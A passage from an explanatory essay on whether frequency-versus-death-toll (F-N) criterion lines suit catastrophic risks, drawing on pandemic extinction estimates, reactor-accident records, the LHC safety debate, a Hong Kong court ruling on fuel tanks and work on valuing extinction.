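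Millett and Snyder-Beattie call this model "naive" and give two other estimates. For the first, they scale up an official risk assessment of research on dangerous viruses to get a 0.016% to 0.8% yearly chance of a pandemic from accident or misuse anywhere in the world. They then assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 would threaten human existence, a figure they describe as somewhat arbitrary. The second comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risk.

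| Method | Yearly chance of extinction | Compared with the US dam floor of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey, engineered pandemics | 2 in 10,000 | about 200 times over |
| Power law for terrorism | 1.4 in a million | slightly over |
| Power law for biological warfare | 5 in 10 million | below |
| Research on dangerous viruses | 1.6 in 100 million to 8 in 10 million | below |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of more than 10,000. This range is tolerable for the paper's purpose because the paper counts the lives of all future generations, which makes preventing extinction at least 100 times more cost-effective than ordinary biosecurity even on its lowest estimate. Applying a risk limit requires more precision. All the estimates fail the British line, but only some fail the American floor.

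Humanity has survived every natural disease so far, but this is weaker evidence about the present risk than about the average past risk if the causes of pandemics have changed. People in earlier centuries did not fly between continents or keep billions of farm animals. The evidence is also limited because any record people could read today would show that humanity survived, even if the risk had been high. Some analysts infer from this record that the worst natural pandemics must be much rarer than the worst artificial ones, which can understate the natural risk.

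### Hazards with no record

There are no past cases of engineered pandemics or AI-caused catastrophes on this scale. A 2022 law required the US government to assess global catastrophic risks over the following 30 years, and the research organisation RAND did the work. Its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) covers asteroids and comets, very large eruptions, pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change and AI. RAND could draw on physical records for impacts and eruptions, but it described AI mainly qualitatively, as a technology that could make the other disasters more likely or harder to manage. It also judged that the risks from human activity were growing. Officials can use such an assessment to decide what to study or prepare for, but it does not provide a frequency to plot against a criterion line.

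Expert forecasts can provide a crude F-N curve, because *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports the 2008 survey's median answers for two death tolls. Participants gave a natural pandemic a 5% chance of killing more than a billion people by 2100 and a 0.05% chance of causing extinction. For engineered pandemics, the figures were 10% and 2%. If the risk is spread evenly over the 92 years to 2100, a natural pandemic that kills more than a billion people would occur about once every 1,800 years, which is close to the most pessimistic of the fitted curves. Between a billion deaths and the whole population of 2008, the answers imply an exponent of about 2.4 for natural pandemics and 0.9 for engineered ones. The participants apparently believed that natural diseases run into limits that a designer could remove. Historical datasets could not have shown this difference because they contain no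 engineered pandemics.

The survey was informal, and nobody had tested how accurate its participants were on other questions. The same historical curves may also have influenced their answers, so agreement between the survey and the curves is weak confirmation. The philosopher Toby Ord later estimated the chance per century of an existential catastrophe at 0.01% from natural pandemics, a fifth of the survey's figure, and about 3% from engineered ones, one and a half times the survey's figure. His estimates cover the permanent loss of human potential as well as extinction.

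Forecasters can improve on questions that resolve within a few years, such as whether an outbreak will spread to another continent, because they find out when they were wrong. They get no such feedback about extinction. Forecasters also give probabilities of AI catastrophe, but a regulator who compared these with a criterion line would be relying on informed opinion, with no past disasters to check it against.

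## Can anyone show that a catastrophe is rarer than once in a billion years?

A limit of one in a billion per year is useful only if an operator can show that a hazard meets it. The most direct evidence would be a long period without a catastrophe. If catastrophes happen at random at a constant rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(-rT). When T is 3/r, that chance is e⁻³, or about 5%, so someone who has seen none in 3/r years can be 95% confident that the true rate is below r. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

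To show that a rate is below one in a billion per year, the rule requires three billion years without an event, about two thirds of the age of the Earth. For the British line extended to eight billion deaths, it requires 2.4 trillion years. The 81 years since a nuclear weapon was last used in war show only that the rate of such use is below 1 in 27 per year. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, which supports an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 per year on the rate of natural extinction, but this bound doesn't account for the fact that we could only observe a record in which humans survived.

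### Why aviation can use one in a billion

Makers of large airliners work to a limit of one in a billion per flight hour. American and European regulators apply it to each type of system failure that could cause a catastrophic crash. They derived it from experience with earlier airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. System failures caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one in ten million per hour for all system failures together. They divided this equally among an assumed 100 types of dangerous failure, which gave one in a billion for each.

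A system with a one in a billion chance of failing each hour would have a 1 in 114,000 chance of failing during a year of continuous use. In a fleet of 10,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year, a failure at that limit would cause a crash about once in 33 years. By the rule of three, the fleet would need a century without such a crash to show that it meets the limit, so manufacturers rely on tests of separate parts. Showing that a pump fails less than once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours of testing, which 100 pumps accumulate in about four months. If an aircraft crashes only when two such pumps fail in the same hour, the calculated rate is one in ten billion per hour, provided the pumps fail independently.

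When such a calculation is wrong, the industry learns of the error from accidents. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and regulators grounded the model until Boeing changed the flight-control software that contributed to both crashes.

Nobody can test the whole world in this way, because there is only one Earth and it provides only one year of data per year. Its parts also do not fail independently, since a war or a pandemic strains hospitals, food supplies and governments at the same time. If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the design.

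### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Without direct evidence, a claim of extreme rarity has to rest on a theoretical argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument itself is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

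P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. A safety report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose a report puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 10⁻¹². Suppose also that the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the catastrophe would have a one in a million chance if it did. The first term is almost exactly 10⁻¹², and the second is 0.001 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. The total is about 10⁻⁹, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

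*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist at CERN, speaking at an Oxford conference, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) below 10⁻⁴⁰. The next table shows that this figure matters little unless the other two inputs are also tiny.

| Reported chance | Chance of a flaw | Chance of catastrophe if flawed | Total |
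|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻¹² | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻¹² | 1 in a million | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹² |

Even the last row fails the extended British line, which allows 1.3 × 10⁻¹² for an event that kills everyone.

To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues collected error rates from several fields. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but according to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. About 11% of statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained mistakes, mostly in rounding and transcription. Even with lives at stake, hospital staff get 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong.

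An argument can also fail because its model or its underlying theory is wrong. In 1954, the American nuclear test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out the contribution of lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it.

These figures measure how often people make mistakes, not how often a mistake hides a catastrophe. A rounding error in a medical paper seldom reverses its conclusion. The figures make it hard to believe that the chance of a flaw is as low as 1 in a million, but they don't establish that it is 1 in 1,000 for any particular report.

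The collider dispute offers closer evidence. The argument from exploding stars, a key part of the safety case for Brookhaven's collider, takes about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the argument. The early analyses also failed to account for the fact that only survivors can count past catastrophes. The collider had run for five years before the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom corrected this. Their corrected bound was still below 10⁻¹² per year, so the flaw had not concealed a large risk.

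### How far the chance of error can shrink

Physicists can offer several arguments for the same conclusion. Ord and colleagues praise a later safety analysis of the LHC for doing this. It argued that any black holes the collider made would evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep their electric charge, and similar black holes made by cosmic rays would then have become trapped in the Earth and destroyed it already. If black holes could both survive and lose their charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

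If each of the three arguments had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. But arguments can share an assumption or an author. If there is even a 1 in 100,000 chance of a mistake that defeats all three, they are 10,000 times more likely to fail together than multiplying their separate chances would suggest. Adding a fourth argument with the same weakness would not reduce that 1 in 100,000 chance.

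Evidence from nature, such as the cosmic-ray collisions used to bound the risk from particle colliders, depends less on theory. An engineered virus has no equally close natural counterpart, so its maker could not bound its risk in the same way.

The hardest number to choose is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, that allows a 1.5 in ten million chance of destroying the Earth. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a chance that low without further argument.

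They had no argument for a higher value either. A physicist could reply that most mistakes in physics have nothing to do with destroying planets, use a value of one in a billion, and pass the test easily. The safety case therefore depends on a number that nobody knows how to measure, which is a serious problem for an operator who has to prove compliance. The formula doesn't show that the collider was dangerous.

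If an argument puts a probability at 10⁻¹², doubt about the argument is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because almost any other value is higher. Some tiny probabilities can still be trusted. A lottery organiser, for example, can rely on odds of one in many millions because the mechanism is simple and the odds can be checked against the number of winners.

Some critics worried that this reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects a pencil with the end of the world, so dropping it is no more dangerous than holding on to it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the same worry about AI and replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. It adds that officials often have to use contested expert estimates because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to act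 on rough estimates, but they cannot show that a hazard meets a limit of 10⁻¹².

### Predicted and observed reactor accidents

Nuclear engineers have the longest experience of estimating the chance of rare disasters and then comparing those estimates with what happens. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* on event trees, which trace how an initial failure might develop, and fault trees, which combine the failure rates of parts into a failure rate for each safety system. The study estimated the chance per reactor-year at 1 in 20,000 for a core melt and 1 in 100 million for an accident with 1,000 or more deaths.

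These figures drew on only about 200 reactor-years of commercial operation, all without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record supported an upper bound of 1 in 67 per reactor-year on the chance of a core melt. The study's estimates were lower than this bound by a factor of 300 for core melts and 1.5 million for the deadliest accidents, and those reductions had to come from the trees. The study acknowledged that nobody could prove it had included every sequence of failures, but said it was unlikely to have missed an important one.

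The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then commissioned a review led by the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound but could not tell whether the study's core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, partly because it handled common causes (single events that disable several safety systems at once) badly. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could establish. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

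Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* defended the study's numbers as probably pessimistic. Its best guess was that the average core melt rate was 12 times too high, which would make the true rate one in 240,000 reactor-years.

In March 1979, six months after the Lewis review, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Later counts of core melts differ over what to include. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) includes small meltdowns and counts the three reactors that melted at Fukushima in 2011 separately. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) counts Fukushima once because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. The industry's tally, in the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, includes only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl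 and Fukushima.

| Source | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reactor Safety Study*, prediction | – | – | 1 in 20,000 |
| Raju | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| World Nuclear Association | 3 | over 20,000 | about 1 in 7,000 |

The prediction falls outside Rose and Sweeting's 95% confidence interval, which runs from one core melt in 1,442 reactor-years to one in 13,548. At the predicted rate, the chance of four or more core melts in that time would have been 0.7%. But the prediction was for American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl had a different design. American reactors had one core melt in 3,731 reactor-years, which had a 17% chance of happening at the predicted rate, so the American record alone doesn't contradict the prediction.

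Larger accidents fit the calculations less well. In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) compared typical estimates with experience and found two to four large releases of radioactivity where even a cautious calculation predicted 0.1. They warned against drawing broad conclusions from so few events. Using a list of 99 incidents, large and small, they also found that losses above a billion dollars were about a hundred times as frequent as calculated.

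Old accidents may overstate the present risk. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* notes that most core melts happened in the industry's early years, many of them at research reactors, and that operators have learned since. Rose and Sweeting did find that incidents of all kinds fell by a factor of 2.5, from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010, whereas manufacturers claim core-melt rates of only one to seven in ten million per reactor-year for some newer designs. Raju shows that the past rate was almost certainly higher than that, but the accidents happened in older reactors, so this casts doubt on the method of calculation without refuting the claims for new ones. By the rule of three, confirming a rate of one in ten million would take 30 million reactor-years without a core melt, or about 67,000 years at the present rate of some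 450 reactor-years a year.

Fukushima shows how such calculations can go wrong. The site had 13 backup diesel generators, and the tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. Raju calculates that if each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, the chance of 12 failing together would be about 1 in 100 billion.

The 1975 estimate for core melts was wrong by a factor of roughly three to ten, depending on how the melts are counted, which is respectable given how little experience the engineers had. The error could be found because reactors had accumulated thousands of years of operation. Checking the study's figure for accidents that kill 1,000 people would take 300 million reactor-years without one.

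### The airport fuel depot

An analyst who cannot calculate the frequency of a rare accident may decide to leave it out. The Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal's *Shiu Wing Steel Limited v Director of Environmental Protection* (2006) concerned a possible accident that consultants had omitted for this reason. The city's Airport Authority wanted to store aviation fuel beside a steel mill, in up to 12 tanks of 35,000 cubic metres each. A wall around the tanks would contain an ordinary leak, but if a tank burst and emptied all at once, fuel could surge over the wall and catch fire among the hot steel.

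The consultants listed ways a tank might burst and dismissed each one. They did not expect bad welds, because the builders would control quality, or corrosion, because the operators would monitor it. They ruled out an aircraft crash because the site was not near a flight path. They then calculated the risk from a tank losing 10% of its fuel. At a meeting in April 2002, environmental officials agreed that a total loss was not credible, and in August they approved the project.

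Published failure rates for such tanks ranged from 1 in 5 million to 1 in 100,000 per tank-year. For 12 tanks, that gives a yearly frequency of about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 8,000. If every such failure sent burning fuel into the mill, the risk would exceed Hong Kong's limit of 0.001/N with more than eight deaths at the upper rate, or more than 400 at the lower rate. Whether the depot passed could therefore have depended on the omitted scenario.

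Two lower courts sided with the government, but in July 2006 the Court of Final Appeal quashed the approval and the permit. It held that the consultants had to calculate the risk of a tank losing all its contents because they had identified this as a hazard. The government's lawyer had argued that they could leave it out as not credible, but the court said he was confusing an accident with its causes. Tanks elsewhere had suddenly lost all their fuel, and ruling out the known causes did not rule out a cause that nobody had foreseen. The court also pointed to the F-N graph in the government's own rules, which extends down to one in a billion per year and so requires frequencies even for accidents that nobody would "expect". An official had testified that the omitted risk would fall in the acceptable region anyway, but the court replied that nobody could know this before calculating it.

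The ruling concerned Hong Kong's documents, and the court noted that British guidance gives analysts more discretion. The court also left room to ignore fanciful scenarios, such as an attack by Martians, an example from a lower-court judge. Its test was whether the accident had happened at similar facilities. That test works for fuel tanks but gives no guidance on a catastrophe that has never happened anywhere.

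### What a "not credible" label removes

When the consultants set aside the total loss of a tank, they also stopped looking at its consequences. The court found that nobody had estimated how many people would die in the mill. Analysts could have estimated this without knowing how often tanks burst, and the public and the officials would then have known how much depended on the missing frequency.

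A frequency floor like the one for Australian dams also reflects the fact that nobody can demonstrate very low rates, but it keeps the dam and its possible death toll on the graph. A "not credible" label treats the same lack of knowledge as evidence of safety. For a heavy-tailed hazard such as a pandemic, the label can remove most of the risk from the calculation. Hong Kong's cut-off of one in a billion per year is better than an unexplained judgement because analysts must calculate a frequency before they exclude anything, but the argument behind that frequency may still be wrong.

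Lewis and colleagues had recommended a more honest approach in 1978 for cases where data are poor. Analysts should still trace how an accident could unfold and state the limits of what they know, but should not be pressed to quantify what they cannot. An official would then have to decide whether to accept the risk of a severe accident whose frequency is very uncertain.

The Hong Kong project continued after the Airport Authority did the missing work. The South China Morning Post's *Consultant insists risk from aviation fuel tanks acceptable* reports that the Authority's second assessment covered the total failure of a tank and found the risk acceptable, although opponents disputed this. The government issued a new permit in May 2007, ten months after the judgment (*Fuel facility environment permit granted*, 2007).

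## Is a criterion line the right rule for catastrophes?

A criterion line could lead a regulator to the wrong decision even if analysts knew the exact frequency of every accident, because the verdict depends on a single point of the F-N curve. Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that the lines give unreasonable and inconsistent judgements. They recommended minimising expected disutility instead, which is the average yearly harm from accidents, with each accident weighted by how bad it is.

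### Judging a plant by its worst point

Under the British line, 0.01/N, a plant can fail even though it has fewer expected deaths than a plant that passes. Imaginary plant A can have only one kind of accident, which kills 100 people and has a frequency of 1.2 in 10,000 per year. It fails because the limit at 100 deaths is 1 in 10,000. Imaginary plant B has an F-N curve that follows the line exactly from one death to 1,000 and then drops to zero. It passes because its curve never crosses the line. Plant B has 0.075 expected deaths a year, more than six times plant A's 0.012.

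Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* compares the second plant with one whose single accident lies exactly on the line. The two plants are equally acceptable under the criterion, although their expected deaths differ by a factor of 7.5. If the second plant's curve followed the line to eight billion deaths, the factor would be 23.

A regulator who applies the line is in effect dividing the plant's frequency by the limit at every death toll and keeping only the largest ratio:

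v = max F(N)/C(N)

where C(N) is now the criterion line. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, call v the plant's intolerability. It is 1.2 for the plant with one accident and 1 for the plant that follows the line. A regulator who chose between two designs in this way would take the one with the smaller v, which decision theorists call a minimax rule because it minimises a maximum. An operator whose plant already touches the line at 100 deaths could add accidents of every other size, up to the line, without raising v at all.

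The verdict can also change when officials change what they count as a single hazard. Evans and Høj's example, scaled to the British line, has one plant whose accident kills 10 people once in 1,000 years and another whose accident kills 100 people once in 10,000 years. Each is exactly at the limit. If the plants merge and keep both allowances, their joint limit is 0.02/N. Accidents that kill ten or more people then have a frequency of 1.1 in 1,000 per year against a limit of 2 in 1,000, so v falls to 0.55 although neither plant has become safer. Even if each plant had been 50% over its limit, the merged plant would pass, with a v of 0.825. But if the regulator gives the merged plant only one allowance, v is 1.1 and it fails, although both of its parts passed.

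Expected disutility avoids this problem because it adds up. The analyst multiplies the frequency f of each accident by a number u(n) for the harm of n deaths, and sums the results:

expected disutility = f₁ × u(n₁) + f₂ × u(n₂) + ...

Two plants that are each exactly at their limit are then at the joint limit when they merge. If u(n) = n, the total is the expected number of deaths per year, and a limit of 0.05 would reverse the verdicts on the first pair of plants.

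### What the lines are good for

Regulators still have practical reasons to keep criterion lines, which many use only as a screen. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) describe a two-step procedure in which officials discard the options that fail the limit and then compare the costs and benefits of the rest. A crude rule may be good enough for the first step, but Rheinberger and Treich see no sound theory behind such limits and doubt that a rule without one can support regulatory decisions. Screening first also means that officials never weigh the benefits of the options they discard.

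Lines also make officials more accountable. A resident can see from the graph at what death toll a plant exceeds its limit, and can ask why officials approved it. With expected disutility, the resident would have to understand and dispute the function u(n). In *Why De Minimis?*, Adler (2007) considers a related argument about American risk regulation, that legislators might prefer a sharp numerical threshold, whose breaches are easy to detect, because officials do not always apply vague moral standards properly. But Adler points out that compliance with a threshold can be hard to monitor too, since experts can contest the risk assessment behind the number. In the Hong Kong fuel depot case, everyone agreed on where the line was, but not on which accidents to compare with it.

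Criterion lines have another advantage for heavy-tailed hazards. An analyst whose estimate of the frequency of accidents with a billion deaths is wrong by a factor of 1,000 can still be right about accidents with 100, and a line keeps the two estimates separate. In a sum of expected deaths, the error about a billion deaths would outweigh everything else. Using a line therefore protects the well-understood part of the curve, but it is little help to someone who only wants to assess the risk of a billion deaths.

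### How much worse is one large disaster?

Anyone who switches to expected disutility has to choose u(n), the harm of n deaths, and the slope of a criterion line already implies a choice. On a line with slope -a, an accident that kills N people has a frequency of C/N^a. Accidents along the line are equally bad in expectation only if u(N) is proportional to N^a. Each death in an accident that kills N people then counts N^(a-1) times as much as a death in an accident that kills one.

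A criterion line with slope -1 gives every death the same weight, while one with slope -2 gives a death among a million deaths a million times the weight of a lone death. Høj expresses this in money, using an example value of seven million Swiss francs for a single death.

| Deaths in one event | Weight of each death at slope -2 | Implied harm of the event (francs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 million |
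| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7 trillion |
| 1 million | 1 million | 7 × 10¹⁸ |
| 8 billion | 8 billion | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |

Høj stops at 1,000 deaths, where the figures are already hard to believe, and notes that the world produces less than 100 trillion francs' worth of goods and services a year. A million deaths would do harm equal to 70,000 years of that output. Covid-19, with 14.8 million excess deaths in two years, would have done harm equal to 15 million years of it.

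HSE's reasons for disliking large accidents, such as disruption, fear and lost production, are real, but nothing suggests that these effects grow with the square of the number of deaths. Høj recommends estimating them directly. In a global disaster, many of them would kill people, as when trade breaks down and causes famine. An analyst who has already counted those deaths in N shouldn't count them again through the slope. A smaller exponent is easier to defend. If harm grows as N^1.2, each death in a disaster that kills a million people has 16 times the weight of a death in an accident that kills one.

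In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) questioned whether any power of N could describe an accident's impact on society. They argued that much of the impact depends on what the accident signals about future ones. The core melt at Three Mile Island had no immediate victims, but it greatly harmed the nuclear industry because people took it as a warning.

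### Do people want scale aversion?

Engineers have often justified steep lines by saying that the public minds one large accident more than many small ones. Survey evidence mostly contradicts this. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 show the opposite, three support the engineers' claim and three are mixed.

In one of these studies, more than 70% of several hundred students preferred reducing accidents that kill one person to reducing accidents that kill 300, even though reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%. In another, 67% of 222 people asked about the London Underground thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, while 20% thought the single accident was worse. The exceptions include a study of 22 senior French officials, who were strongly averse to large accidents, and one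 about nuclear power. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that people dread nuclear accidents because they cannot control them, whereas drivers feel some control over the risk of a crash.

These answers are weak evidence about catastrophes. The choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. Wording also changes the results. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one in three chance of saving everyone and otherwise would save nobody. The certain result was chosen by 72% of people when the programmes were described in terms of lives saved, but by only 22% when they were described in terms of deaths.

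People also struggle to feel the difference between large numbers, which psychologists call numbing. Being barely more upset by 1,000 deaths than by 100 does not show that the other 900 matter less. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared three problems, each with 200 expected deaths: 200 certain deaths, an even chance of 400, and a one in a million chance of 200 million. He argued that governments should give priority to the third, because losing about two thirds of the American population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people, but he feared that they would put it last. The surveys therefore undermine the claim that a steep line follows the public's wishes, but they do not settle whether a steep line is right.

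### Fairness against catastrophe

People also care about how a risk is shared, and Keeney (1980) showed that this can conflict with avoiding disasters. Suppose that two people face independent risks, and that a government can shift risk between them but cannot reduce the total. If one person has a 20% chance of dying and the other has none, there are 0.2 expected deaths and they cannot both die. If each has a 10% chance, the expected number of deaths is the same, but the chance that both die rises from zero to 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Keeney proved more generally that anyone who always prefers the more equal distribution must also accept a greater chance of many deaths for the same expected number.

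Surveys have produced conflicting results about which goal people would give up. Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk*, asked people whether society should sacrifice one unidentified person in a group of 100 or expose all 100 to independent 1 in 100 risks of death. Of the 118 people who answered, 100 chose the sacrifice, which ensures that no more than one person dies. When a later study repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the shared risk.

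Keeney's conflict arises when officials decide where to put dangerous plants, but it applies less to a global catastrophe. As Rheinberger and Treich note, the proof assumes independent risks, whereas an event that kills everyone gives each person the same risk and the same fate. Concern for fairness can even favour such an event over others with equal expected deaths. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that if one of four aircraft is defective and nobody knows which, a family of four should fly together, because each person's risk is the same either way and some of them are less likely to be left mourning the rest. Extinction is the extreme case, since it leaves nobody bereaved. Few people would find that reassuring, which suggests they object to extinction for reasons other than how the deaths are distributed.

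### Is extinction only a larger N?

On an F-N graph, a disaster that kills 99% of humanity is almost in the same place as one that kills everyone, and the British line requires the second to be just 1% rarer. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought this comparison misses most of what is at stake. *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes* (Warren, 2019) presents his question of whether the difference between no disaster and 99% dead is bigger than the difference between 99% and 100% dead. Parfit expected most people to say it is, because the first difference involves nearly all the deaths. He thought the second was bigger, because the 80 million survivors of a disaster that killed 99% of today's population could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time.

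Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a British sample, using a disaster that kills 80% of people instead of 99%. Among those who ranked no disaster as best and extinction as worst, only 23% thought that going from 80% dead to everyone dead was a larger loss than going from no disaster to 80% dead. This share changed a great deal with the wording.

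| Version of the question | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| Humans die, no further information | 23% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% |
| People become unable to have children, but nobody is killed | 47% |
| A reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% |
| The survivors' descendants would live in a utopia | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and tend not to think about the long term unless prompted. An American sample gave similar results, with 19% for the plain question and 67% for the utopian version. But in the utopian version, people are told that the future will be wonderful, so their answers do not show what they think about the future they expect.

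Parfit's view depends on whether it is a loss if possible future people never exist. Some hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and that never being born deprives nobody. On that view, extinction is terrible because it kills eight billion people, and it is about 1% worse than a disaster that kills 99% of them. The public seems undecided. When Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether one more happy person makes the world better, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral.

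Extinction also leaves nobody to respond, which distinguishes it from smaller disasters even if we place no value on future people. After an ordinary disaster, survivors can compensate the victims' families, find the cause and tighten the limit if it was too loose. A limit for extinction has to be strict enough from the start. This is a reason for a safety margin, but it does not determine how large the margin should be. The same reasoning may apply well below 100% dead, since a disaster that destroyed governments and scientific institutions would also leave few people able to learn from it, although no one knows at what death toll that would happen.

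### From 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²²

To account for future people, Kent supposed that humanity could survive for the billion years that the Earth has left, with a population of about ten billion and lifespans of 100 years. That gives 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ / 10² = 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times the number of people alive. Kent therefore divided the limit by ten million, lowering it from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² per year. The same division would lower the extended British line from about 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁹.

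Kent called the calculation crude, and its result depends almost entirely on how long humanity would otherwise last. The next table repeats the calculation with other assumptions. If other dangers give humanity a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending each year, its average future is 100,000 years instead of a billion. If people discount future lives by 1% a year, the whole future counts for about as much as the present population.

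| Assumption about future people | Lives lost | Yearly limit |
|---|---|---|
| They do not count | 10¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| They count, discounted by 1% a year | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| They count fully, but other dangers end humanity after 100,000 years on average | 10¹³ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| They count fully, and humanity lasts a billion years | 10¹⁷ | 10⁻²² |

The third row has the odd consequence that the limit on a new danger becomes looser when the world is already more dangerous, because there is less future to lose. A regulator who adopted this method would be most lenient when humanity was in the most danger, unless the other dangers were likely to fall.

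Kent saw no good reason to value a stranger alive today above one in a future generation, and cited British policy on nuclear waste, which requires at least as much protection for people in the future as for people today. But that policy protects people who will exist and could fall ill from the waste, and does not imply that officials must bring more people into existence. Kent acknowledged the difficulty by asking who suffers the loss when future generations never live. Kent answered that both they and the present generation do, but conceded that either claim raises problems.

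### When the expected harm has no limit

Replacing the line with expected disutility creates a different problem if the tail is heavy, because the expectation can be infinite. If death tolls follow a power law with no upper limit, expected deaths are infinite when the exponent is 1 or less. Giving large disasters extra weight extends this to higher exponents. If harm grows as N^b, expected harm is infinite whenever the power law's exponent is b or less. A slope of -2 corresponds to b = 2, so expected harm is then infinite for any exponent up to 2.

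Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, found a result known as the dismal theorem. Scientists have too little evidence to put a firm upper bound on the damage from climate change, so the probability distribution of damage has a heavy tail. Weitzman also used a standard economic assumption that the harm from losing a little more consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together these make the expected loss infinite, so under ordinary cost-benefit analysis society should pay almost any price to avoid the risk. Economists usually give distant losses less weight by discounting them, but Weitzman showed that the uncertainty can easily outweigh the discounting.

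In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), the economist William Nordhaus agreed with Weitzman that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal, but argued that the theorem needs special conditions that many uncertain situations do not meet. Other critics objected to its assumption about extreme poverty. Weitzman (2011) replied that the simple ideas behind the theorem mattered more than its technical details. The philosopher Dethier argues that Weitzman and Nordhaus disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities policymakers should consider.

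Expected deaths are finite because no event can kill more than the world population, but giving extra weight to larger events makes the total depend even more on the largest ones. At Cirillo and Taleb's exponent of 0.62, events with more than 800 million deaths account for about three quarters of the expected deaths. If harm grows with the square of the deaths, as with a slope of -2, they account for about 99% of the expected harm. Evans and Verlander's rule is more consistent than a criterion line, but for such a hazard it replaces the whole F-N curve with a single number that depends almost entirely on a guess about the frequency of the largest events.

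### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another way to stop remote possibilities from dominating a decision is to ignore them. Hong Kong's analysts may ignore any accident rarer than one in a billion per year. Risk analysts call a risk small enough to ignore *de minimis*, from a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

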